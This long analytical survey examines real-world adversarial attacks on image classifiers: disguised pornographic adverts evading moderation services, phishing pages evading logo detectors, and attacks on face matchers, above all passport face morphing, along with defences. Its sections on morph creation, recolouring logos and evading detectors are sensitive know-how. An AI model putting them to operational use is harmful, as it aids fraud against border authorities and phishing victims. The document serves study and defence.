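Yahoo's model caught 39.7% of the 4,353 images, Baidu's service 35.5%, Google's about 30% and Clarifai's 28.5%. All four accepted the same 35.6% of the images. These rates apply only to this set of images, so they don't show that leading services missed most pornography in 2018.

A detector's detection rate in this collection can't be read as its rate on all such images, because the collection includes only images that got past at least one of the four detectors. Images that all four caught are missing. Suppose spammers post 10,000 pornographic adverts and all four detectors catch 9,000. The collection then contains the other 1,000. If Google's service catches 300 of those, its detection rate is 30% in the collection but 93% overall, since it caught 9,300 of the 10,000 adverts. These numbers are invented, and the true total is unknown.

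Malèna's false positives could also inflate the share that passed all four detectors. A harmless beach photo that Malèna wrongly flags will normally, and correctly, pass the other detectors, but it then looks like a successfully disguised advert. If 9% of the 4,353 were such photos, the share of real adverts that passed all four would be about 29% instead of 35.6%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers avoided the selection problem by using 250 ordinary pornographic images that they had not chosen for their ability to evade detection. They applied five of the disguises to these images, at four settings each. With suitable settings, all five weakened both of the detectors tested, Google's and Yahoo's. Crude edits therefore worked against the systems of 2018, and the 2026 audit of moderation services found that some still work.

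Accounts could still be removed after their adverts got past a detector. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the adverts, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

The problem may also have been unusually large in China. A smaller check of 80,000 images from popular tweets found six disguised adverts, or about 1 in 13,000. Yuan, Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise explicit pictures.

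### A search for near-invisible attacks

The researchers also searched the images they had found for clean-looking pictures that passed all four detectors with changes people would hardly notice. This kind of attack dominates the academic literature, but they found no examples, even among images without contact details.

Malèna might have missed such images, so the researchers tested it on 200 near-invisible attacks that they made against Yahoo's model with Carlini and Wagner's method. Yahoo's model accepted all 200, and Malèna caught 196. Its failure to find such images in the crawl is therefore evidence that they were rare, and the researchers conclude that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks instead of calculating their edits.

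However, the search could have missed images optimised against a single detector, because it counted only images that passed all four. An advertiser on Tieba presumably had to evade only Baidu's detector, and an image optimised for that might not have passed Google's or Yahoo's.

More important for everyday-looking edits, the search was for changes that people would hardly notice. An optimised colour filter visibly recolours a picture, as an ordinary one does, and viewers can't tell from the picture how someone chose the colours. If an advertiser had calculated the colours of some of the 160 recoloured images, they would still appear in the table as simple colour changes.

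### Phishing pages and copied logos

Phishing is a better place than pornography to look for plausible edits, because the victim of a phishing page may leave if anything looks wrong, while a buyer of pornography will put up with a grainy picture. A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, an email provider or another company to collect passwords. *Attacking logo-based phishing detectors* (2023) describes one kind of detector, which looks for a known logo and then checks the web address. If it finds PayPal's logo on a domain that doesn't belong to PayPal, for example, it classes the page as phishing. Phishers typically imitate only about 200 brands, so it is practical to keep a library of those brands' logos.

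To evade such a detector, the phisher must stop it from recognising the brand while the victim still does. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) argues that the need to deceive people helps the defender, because a copy good enough to fool a person should also resemble the real brand to a model trained on the brand's pages. An adversarial logo is an attempt to fool the person without resembling the brand to the model.

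Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, published screenshots of 100 real phishing pages that had evaded a security company's detector. Gradients are the directions of change that a white-box attacker calculates. Two researchers inspected the pages and tried to infer how each had evaded detection. They found changes that an attacker can make without access to a model. On 25 pages, the impersonated company's name was in a different style, and 23 had a blurry logo. Others had cropped or stretched images or no logo, and eight had a patterned background.

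The company's visual model was only one part of its defences. According to *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a record in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, other components identified the pages as phishing.

Intent is hard to establish, because a blurry logo may be a deliberate attack or just a bad copy. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that only the people who made the pages could confirm the inferred strategies. Inspecting screenshots also biases the findings, because a person can see blur but not faint, carefully calculated noise. The 100 pages are also a small sample, given that the detector missed over 9,000 phishing pages in a single month.

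### Whether victims notice

Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested 28 of the 100 pages on people. They recruited 470 participants and told them the study was about phishing. Half saw legitimate pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw legitimate pages mixed with evasive ones. Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real evasive ones.

The evasive pages were somewhat easier to spot, but still fooled people more than a third of the time. The disguises may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of pages came from different sources and may have differed in quality. Participants also saw screenshots without web addresses.

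The researchers made some evasive pages of their own, which show that a phishing page can evidently look plausible even after a large change to its pixels. Participants recognised only 50% of the pages with a new background image as phishing, about the same as for ordinary phishing pages, but 85% of those with added spelling mistakes. Even when they correctly identified a page with a new background as phishing, they seldom mentioned the background.

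### Misses among 451,514 phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and retrained existing detectors on the same set of brands. For each of six detectors, they then inspected 1,000 missed pages by hand.

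The table covers three detectors that rely on logos. The detection rates are for 312,355 pages imitating brands that the detectors knew. The next two columns split the 1,000 misses into pages whose logo looked much like the real one and pages with a visible change. The last column counts the lookalike logos that the detector found but failed to match, excluding pages that failed other checks, such as the one for a login form.

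| Detector | Pages detected | Misses: similar logo | Misses: visible change | Similar logo, failed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 445 | 555 | 28 |
| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 264 | 736 | 206 |
| Involution | 84.8% | 240 | 760 | 67 |

Visible changes account for most of the misses, but not all of these changes were attacks. Outdated logos were the most common change among Phishpedia's misses, with 194 cases, and a phisher who reuses an old template may not have meant to evade detection. Another 58 cases had recoloured logos. Companies often use their logos in several colours, so a recoloured one need not look suspicious.

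An attacker can also avoid editing logos by imitating a brand the detector doesn't cover. When Ji and colleagues included such brands, Phishpedia's detection rate fell from 88.0% to 70.5%.

The last column of the table contains the main evidence that some offenders use more than crude edits. These 301 logos, about 10% of the 3,000 misses, looked right to a person but scored too low to be detected. Ji and colleagues write that this "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation". Their example is a Facebook logo that appeared authentic but seemed to have changes in places that might affect the detector.

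The measurements don't settle the matter. Most of the scores were somewhat below the threshold. For Phishpedia, for example, they were between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. But every miss has to score below the threshold, and logos that compression or resizing had slightly damaged would be expected to score in the same range.

The researchers also measured how closely the logos matched genuine ones, using PSNR, a score that rises as the pixel difference falls, and reported how many scored above 4. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a score of 4 corresponds to a typical error of about 161, whereas noise that changes each value by at most 8, the usual limit, scores at least 30. A score above 4 is therefore almost no evidence that a change was subtle. The researchers also did not know which logo file each phisher had started from, so they had to choose which genuine logos to compare.

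A more informative test would start with the phisher's source file and compare how much the altered logo lowers the detector's score with how much random changes of the same size lower it. If the phisher had optimised the logo, it should lower the score far more than the random changes do.

### Crude edits and optimised noise in the laboratory

Ji and colleagues compared optimised noise with visible edits on logos they had altered themselves. They placed the logos of 110 brands on screenshots and paired the screenshots with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia detected 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos, 58.8% of those with optimised noise and 53.0% of those with visible edits. The last figure is an average across different edits. Resizing and rotation made little difference, whereas recolouring cut detection to 17.9%.

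The comparison favours the visible edits in one respect, because the researchers calculated the noise on one model and then tried it on others. An attacker with access to Phishpedia's internals might do better with noise, but for someone without access to the detector, a simple change of colour was more effective. The researchers didn't test the logos on users, though they checked 500 of the images by hand to make sure the changes weren't too obvious.

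Evidence from 2026 suggests that phishers still find simple ways around logo detectors. *TraceScope* (2026) describes generic "security update" pages that show no brand. One example, aimed at Korean speakers, had only fields for an email address and password and a warning about a restricted account. These pages don't use adversarial images, since they contain no logo for a model to misread. Existing visual detectors caught roughly 0% to 12% of them. TraceScope, which also examines the code a page loads and how the page behaves, caught 56%.

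### Do offenders need better edits?

The simplest explanation for all this is that crude edits work well enough. The fooling rates in the user study give a rough idea of the incentive. If a detector blocks 90% of visits to an ordinary phishing page and none to an evasive one, then of 1,000 visitors, 100 reach the ordinary page and 49 are fooled, whereas all 1,000 reach the evasive page and 370 are fooled, even though its odd-looking logo puts some people off. These blocking rates are invented, but as long as the evasive page is never blocked, it fools more people whenever the detector stops more than about a quarter of visits to the ordinary one.

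Optimised attacks also take more effort than the literature suggests. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked commercial cloud services directly and found the attacks less effective than published success rates imply. They attribute the gap to common mistakes in earlier studies, many of which tested models on the researchers' own computers. An advertiser who can post a thousand noisy variants has little reason to use optimised attacks.

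The other explanation is that subtle attacks happen but nobody records them, because field collections include only attacks that someone or something noticed. For example, *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines ten months of messages that had passed every security layer at five companies. Recipients had reported these messages, so the collection lacks any that also fooled the recipients.

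This second explanation is weak for pornographic adverts, because Malèna didn't rely on pictures looking odd and caught nearly all of the near-invisible attacks that the researchers made for it. The explanation is more credible for phishing. Even so, a subtle logo can't hide a page for ever, because a strange web address or a robbed customer can expose it, and the logo then ends up in a collection like that of Ji and colleagues. Their 301 unexplained logos are a good place to look for optimised attacks, but we don't yet know whether any of them are.

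Researchers in neighbouring fields still repeat the view that real attackers don't use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, says there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradient-based attacks in a real intrusion. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no observations of its own.

The argument about gradients may also be too narrow. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. The hue-shift attack works in a similar way. A spammer who posts many variants of a picture and reuses those that stay online would also be optimising, but slowly and without mathematics. The 1,238 variants on Tieba are consistent with this, but nothing shows that the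 advertisers tracked which ones stayed online.

The 2018 crawl also predates the diffusion editors that now make plausible changes easy, so it can't show whether advertisers have since adopted them. Advertisers would gain little from these editors as long as noise and stickers get past moderation. Someone who submits a merged passport photo has more to gain from a plausible image, because it has to pass an official as well as a machine.

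## Tests of face recognition and identity checks

A classifier sorts pictures into categories, while a face matcher compares two pictures and estimates whether they show the same person. A phone compares the face of whoever is holding it with its owner's stored face, and an automatic border gate compares the traveller's face with their passport photo. An attacker who can change either picture may be able to change the result.

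### How a face matcher compares two faces

A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, usually several hundred. During training it learns to give similar lists to photos of the same person. A common measure of how similar two lists a and b are is

s(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / ( ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ )

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The score is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The matcher declares a match if the score reaches a threshold.

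Suppose the lists had only three numbers and the threshold were 0.5. The stored face is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the visitor's is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The score is 0.48, so the matcher rejects the visitor. If an edit moves the visitor's second number from 0 to 0.05, the score rises to 0.52 and the matcher accepts them.

To set the threshold, the operator scores many pairs of photos of different people and decides what share may wrongly pass, which is called the false-match rate. *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests matchers at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000. Raw scores from different products are not comparable. Grother, who works on NIST's face tests, has presented examples in which a score of 0.41 was a strong match for one company's 2025 matcher, while 0.56 was a failed match for another company's 2014 matcher.

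### Two goals and two ways in

An attacker can avoid recognition by pushing the match score below the threshold, which almost any large enough change to the face will achieve. Impersonating a particular person is harder because the attacker has to raise the score with that person's photo, and random changes seldom do that. Raising the threshold makes impersonation more difficult, but it also makes avoiding recognition easier and rejects more legitimate users.

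How the picture reaches the matcher matters just as much. An applicant who uploads a passport photo controls every pixel, while a person in front of a camera can change only what the camera sees, for instance with make-up, glasses or a picture on a screen. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance on merged photos, also mentions injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a file into the system in place of the camera's picture. This gives someone who is supposed to be on camera the same control over the picture as someone uploading a file.

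### Edited hair, skin and glasses

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face matchers by editing one feature of a face, such as hair colour or glasses. Their method starts with an image editor that can add or remove 17 such attributes. The editor turns the photo into a grid of internal features, f, and the edited version into another grid, f_new. The attack blends the two:

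f* = β ⊙ f + (1 − β) ⊙ f_new

The symbol ⊙ means that every feature has its own β between 0 and 1. If a feature is 2 in the original and 3 in the edited version, a β of 0.25 gives 2.75. The editor then turns the blend back into a picture. Because every feature stays between its two values, the picture should resemble both versions.

The attack adjusts the βs to minimise

max( κ, distance to the target person ) + λ · (roughness of β)

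where κ is the distance at which the matcher declares a match. The second term keeps neighbouring βs similar, which avoids blotches. Qiu and colleagues also tried a single slider between the original and the edited attribute, and it fooled the main test matcher only 0.08% of the time. With a separate β for each feature, the attack almost always succeeded at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, edits to the mouth or eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while pale skin and glasses held up better.

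These results required access to the matcher's internals. When Qiu and colleagues tried the images on three other matchers at the looser rate, only 2% to 24% succeeded. The attack stopped altering an image once the distance reached κ, so it could easily fail on a matcher that measured faces slightly differently. When they made the images for the stricter rate and tested them at the looser one, 62% to 89% succeeded on other matchers.

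They used an even stricter setting to attack two commercial services, Face++ and AliYun, without sending them any trial queries. The table gives the percentage of altered faces that the services accepted as the target person, at two false-match rates.

| Attack | Face++, 1 in 1,000 | Face++, 1 in 10,000 | AliYun, 1 in 1,000 | AliYun, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's noise | 37.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 9.5 |
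| Edited face with the same noise | 47.5 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| Best other noise attack | 56.1 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| SemanticAdv | 67.7 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 19.5 |

SemanticAdv did best in every test, though on AliYun at the stricter rate its lead over ordinary noise was only 1.5 points. Part of its advantage may come from extra tries. Qiu and colleagues made 17 versions of each face with SemanticAdv, compared with one for Carlini and Wagner's attack. When they counted successes per face, a face counted as a success if any version worked.

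The pictures were also less convincing than the word "semantic" suggests. At the strictest setting, 77 viewers picked SemanticAdv's pictures as reasonable-looking in 39% of trials. Carlini and Wagner's pictures scored 30%. A score of 50% would mean the pictures looked as good as the alternative. The edited photo still shows the attacker, only with different hair, so an official who compared it with a photo of the target would see two different people.

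These results are from 2019 and don't show what either service would accept today. A defence's performance against noise is a poor guide to its performance against edits that look natural. An adversarially trained matcher was right on 46.7% of images under a standard noise attack but on only 10% under SemanticAdv. A detector that looks for mismatches in facial attributes didn't help against this attack either, since it flagged 8% of SemanticAdv's pictures and 10% of harmless ones.

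### Attributes and a gender classifier

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues applied a similar idea to an easier target, a classifier that labels faces as male or female and was 99.7% accurate on ordinary photos. They had full access to the classifier and adjusted the sliders of existing face editors until the label changed.

On 500 photos, adding or changing glasses cut the classifier's accuracy to 52%, changing apparent age cut it to 35%, and changing the nose cut it to 14%. Editing three attributes together cut it to 1% to 3%. A different editor was much less effective, leaving accuracy at 70% with five attributes and 39% with six. In that editor's first test, the optimised edits did less damage than the worst of ten random edits, which cut accuracy to 33%.

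The classifier was usually right about random edits made with the first editor, so the careful choice of settings caused most of its errors there. But some of the edits could change a person's answer too. For example, the second editor could add a moustache, and a viewer who then called the face male would agree with the classifier. The results also don't directly show how well identity checks would hold up against such edits. A gender classifier has two possible answers, and switching between them is much easier than making a face match one particular stranger's.

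### Glasses and make-up in front of a camera

Glasses worked well in both studies, which helps explain why researchers so often use them for wearable attacks. They cover a part of the face that matchers rely on, and nobody finds them suspicious. Joshi and colleagues mention a method by Sharif and others that uses a generative model to alter faces with eyeglasses to confuse a face recogniser. An attacker could print such a pattern on a real pair of frames.

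A printed pattern has to work under conditions that the attacker cannot fix in advance. Let v stand for one combination of head angle, lighting and distance. The attacker needs a pattern θ that minimises the average over many such combinations:

(1/n) Σ_v distance( v(face wearing θ), target )

Each added condition rules out patterns that work only from one angle. The printer also limits the available colours. Make-up is harder still, because the wearer has to reproduce the design by hand on a face that moves. A success rate for make-up added to a digital photo is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on skin. Tests of digital glasses, including those by Qiu and colleagues, are similarly weak evidence of how well real glasses would work.

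### One photo for two people

A face morph is a photo that blends two people's faces so that either can pass as the person shown. In the usual fraud, one of the two has no criminal record and applies for a passport with the morph. The photo looks enough like the applicant that the passport office issues a genuine passport. The applicant then gives it to the other person, who travels on it.

A morph isn't strictly an adversarial image, because it has no single correct identity and people tend to make the same mistake as the matcher. Making one also requires no knowledge of the matcher. But a morph looks more plausible than any of the attacks described so far.

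The traditional way to morph two faces is to mark points such as the corners of the eyes on both, shift each matching pair to its average position and blend the pixels. This often leaves double outlines around the irises, nostrils or hair. A forger can paint over these in a photo editor, then print and scan the picture to hide the remaining traces. According to Ngan and Grother, free phone apps can also make morphs and require little expertise.

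The similarity formula shows why the trick works. Let a and b be the two people's lists, scaled so that ‖a‖ = ‖b‖ = 1, and let s be the similarity between them. If the morph's list points exactly halfway between them, its similarity to each person is

√( (1 + s) / 2 )

For two unrelated faces, s is about 0 and the result is 0.71, well above the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example. But a live photo never matches a passport photo perfectly. If a person's live photo normally scores 0.7 against their own passport photo, it scores only about 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.50, against the morph, which is borderline. If the two people look alike and s is 0.3, the score is 0.56 and both people should pass. This calculation is simplified, since a real morph need not fall exactly halfway between the two faces, but it shows why fraudsters look for partners who resemble them.

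### Morphs made with a diffusion model

*StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) applies the halfway idea directly. It trains two small add-ons for Stable Diffusion, each on a photo of one person, and averages their weights. It also uses a face recogniser to extract a list of numbers from ten photos of each person, and guides the image generator with the halfway point between the two lists. Training takes about 33 minutes per person, and each morph takes about a minute.

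Because the generator draws the whole head and shoulders from scratch, it leaves no double hairlines. On one set of 102 people, an automatic score for face photo quality averaged 85 for the morphs and 57 for the genuine photos. Morphs made with older methods scored between 44 and 71. Passport offices that accept online applications increasingly run such quality checks, which would be more likely to reject an honest applicant's photo than one of these morphs. The scores may not show whether officials would find the morphs convincing, since automatic scores predicted human ratings badly in the SCOOTER study.

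The morphs fooled four academic matchers about as well as older kinds of morph did. They were slightly less effective on the first set of faces, but much more likely to fool several matchers at once on the second. The matchers used a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times NIST's. Kabbani and colleagues also paired the most similar faces they could find, as a fraudster would.

### Better matchers, same weakness

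NIST measures a matcher's vulnerability to morphs as the share of morphs that match both people. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports on a 2026 talk by Mei Ngan, who showed results for five leading developers. Over seven years, their matchers had become far less likely to reject genuine pairs, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

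The calculation above suggests why a better matcher can accept more morphs. It recognises people despite poor lighting or ten years of ageing, so a live photo might score 0.9 instead of 0.7 against the person's own passport. The score against a morph of two unrelated people would then rise from 0.50 to 0.64, and more morphs would be accepted if the threshold stayed at 0.5.

The operator could instead use the improvement to raise the threshold to 0.75. That would stop this morph and still admit most genuine travellers, though it would turn away more of those whose faces have changed. It would not stop a morph of two close lookalikes, which would score about 0.80 if their similarity s is 0.6. Ngan hopes that matchers able to tell twins apart will also solve the morphing problem. This makes sense because such a matcher would give even lookalikes a low s.

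### What officials notice

Matching strangers' faces is hard even without any manipulation. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), students presented photo cards to 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. The officers accepted 14% of photos that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of genuine ones. The photos of other people came from a group of only 17 students of the same sex, so a real fraudster could probably find a closer match. Officers with twenty years' experience did no better than recent recruits.

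Morphs, which blend two people's faces, make it much harder to tell whether a photo shows the person presenting it. In *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019), 47 students showed strangers on a university campus a passport-sized photo and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The 1,410 strangers, who each saw one photo, said yes to 83% of genuine photos, 16% of photos of a lookalike and 49% of morphs of the student and the lookalike.

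Hardly anyone suspected an edit. The students next asked whether there was any reason not to accept the picture as an ID photo. Of the 470 people who had seen a morph, 15 mentioned something like computer manipulation and another 14 said vaguely that the face or hair looked odd. After reading a sheet of tips, 64% of the people with a morph correctly identified it, but 36% of those with a genuine photo also said theirs was a morph.

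In 18 of 19 pairs, strangers accepted the same morph more often for one person than for the other. The morph doesn't need to resemble the applicant and the traveller equally, however. If the passport office is lenient, they can make it look more like the traveller, who will face the border guard.

Those participants were members of the public. In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested officials from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport staff and forensic examiners. The researchers retouched many of the morphs by hand and told the officials to look for morphs. In one test, 469 officials saw a questioned photo beside a trusted one, and in the other, 410 officials saw only the questioned photo. The table gives their average accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

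| Group | With a trusted photo (%) | Single photo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| Border guards | 64.7 | 55.2 |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| All officials | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| Students | 56.9 | not tested |

Border guards who had only the passport photo did barely better than chance. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 99.5% in the first test. The length of their training in face comparison made no significant difference, but that training teaches them to tell people apart and seldom covers morphs.

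Researchers disagree about whether special training would help people detect morphs. In the 2018 study *Detecting morphed passport photos*, people started at chance and improved clearly after tips and practice. Kramer and colleagues repeated the procedure with better morphs and found no improvement. During practice, their participants told the morph from a genuine photo 51% of the time, compared with 89% in the earlier study. The earlier morphs had ghostly outlines of a second face, which participants were told to look for. Training officials to spot flaws that a forger can remove may therefore give them false confidence.

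Godage and colleagues found that participants' accuracy on pairs of photos rose from 58% in the first hundred to 69% in the last. But the program showed participants their scores along the way, whereas passport officers rarely learn theirs on the job, and every participant knew to expect morphs. White and colleagues instead recommend choosing staff for natural ability, as did the psychologist David Robertson at a 2026 workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

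### Cases at the border

Morphing is the only attack in this section with documented real-world use. In 2018, activists merged a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and used the image to obtain a genuine German passport, according to Help Net Security's *Detecting face morphing*. Criminals have also sold passports obtained this way. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2023) cites a Slovenian police report of more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in the 12 months to September 2021, in which Albanian citizens bought Slovenian passports to reach Canada via Vienna and Warsaw.

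Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports over 1,000 discovered cases across Europe. That figure is hard to reconcile with a survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries, described in Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. About half the agencies had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, so together they had found perhaps 50 at most. Most of the cases may come from a few places where a trade has developed, as in Slovenia, or from agencies that did not answer the survey.

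Neither number measures how common morphs are. People spotted most of the cases in the survey, but the experiments suggest that people miss many. Ngan and Grother say that nobody knows the prevalence and that measuring it would require technical means of detection.

### Software that looks for morphs

Morph detectors come in two types. A single-image detector searches the submitted photo for traces of blending. Ngan and Grother report that these detectors work well on morphs made with software represented in their training data, and often very poorly on others. A differential detector compares the photo with a trusted picture of the person, such as one taken at the border gate. It usually compares identity rather than looking for blending traces, so its accuracy depends less on how the forger made the morph.

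In Godage and colleagues' comparison, one differential detector caught every morph and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine photos. Another caught every morph only because it flagged every photo. In NIST's harder test, according to Ngan's 2026 talk, a leading differential detector caught about 72% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photos.

For a passport office, that 1% could be the larger problem. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a day, five of them with morphs. The detector would find three or four of the five and flag about 100 honest applicants. Ngan and Grother's general advice is to set the threshold so that it produces no more flags than staff can investigate. Ngan suggests running the detector in the background at first and checking flagged cases afterwards.

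An investigator can check for a morph using evidence beyond the photo's appearance. A morph should match the traveller less well than a genuine passport photo, so a middling score is a warning sign, though age and poor lighting can also cause one. A mole or the shape of an ear may differ between the passport photo and the traveller. Any fingerprints stored in the passport will belong to only one of the two people in the morph. When someone renews a passport, a search of earlier applicants may return two different people with high scores for the same photo.

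### Cloaking a face for privacy

Ordinary people also have reasons to defeat face recognition, since companies can build a search engine for faces from photos they collect on the web. Fawkes, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, makes small changes to photos before their owner posts them. The changes are meant to make a company's system learn a misleading version of the face, so that it fails to recognise a later, unaltered picture. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022. A similar tool, LowKey, makes more noticeable changes.

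Cloaking is fragile because one good match is enough to identify someone. Suppose a company has ten cloaked photos of a person, which each score 0.3 against a new street photo, and one old uncloaked photo posted by a friend, which scores 0.7. If the threshold for a match is 0.5, the company finds the person. Tests of Fawkes have had mixed results. As with MIRAGE, an upgrade to the company's software could also undo the protection on photos already posted.

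Make-up in everyday styles could protect someone from face recognition by street cameras, where editing image files doesn't help. Avoiding recognition this way is slightly easier than impersonating someone, because the make-up only has to lower the match score. But it would have to work every time a camera records the wearer, and a single clear frame could be enough to identify them.

CV dazzle, a cruder method from around 2010, uses bold blocks of make-up and asymmetrical hair to stop software from finding a face, the step before matching. The design exploited how the face detectors of that time worked, so it may not hide a face from current ones. It also makes the wearer conspicuous to human observers, who can still follow them.

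### Taking the photo under supervision

Refusing to accept files from applicants is the surest defence against altered files. Ngan and Grother recommend that staff take the passport photo in person, or that certified photographers send it directly to the authority. Germany has adopted a similar rule that photos must come from the passport office or, in digital form, from a photographer, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. Taking photos under supervision would stop SemanticAdv pictures as well as morphs.

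An unattended photo booth is less safe, because someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph. The booth needs a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Phone apps need one too, along with protection against injected files. However, a liveness check at the border cannot detect a morph that is already in a passport, because the traveller is a real person and the state has already certified the false photo.

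Comparing several pictures or using a second matcher helps mainly against optimised edits. Qiu and colleagues' pictures seldom fooled another matcher at the same threshold unless they were made to pass a stricter threshold, so a border gate with two different matchers would stop many of them. Patterned glasses would have to work in every frame of a short video. These checks are much less effective against a morph, because it contains real features of both faces and does not depend on the quirks of one model.

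Requiring supervised photos also takes time to have its full effect, because many passports are valid for ten years. If an office accepted a morph the day before it introduced the requirement, the resulting passport could still be used to cross borders a decade later.
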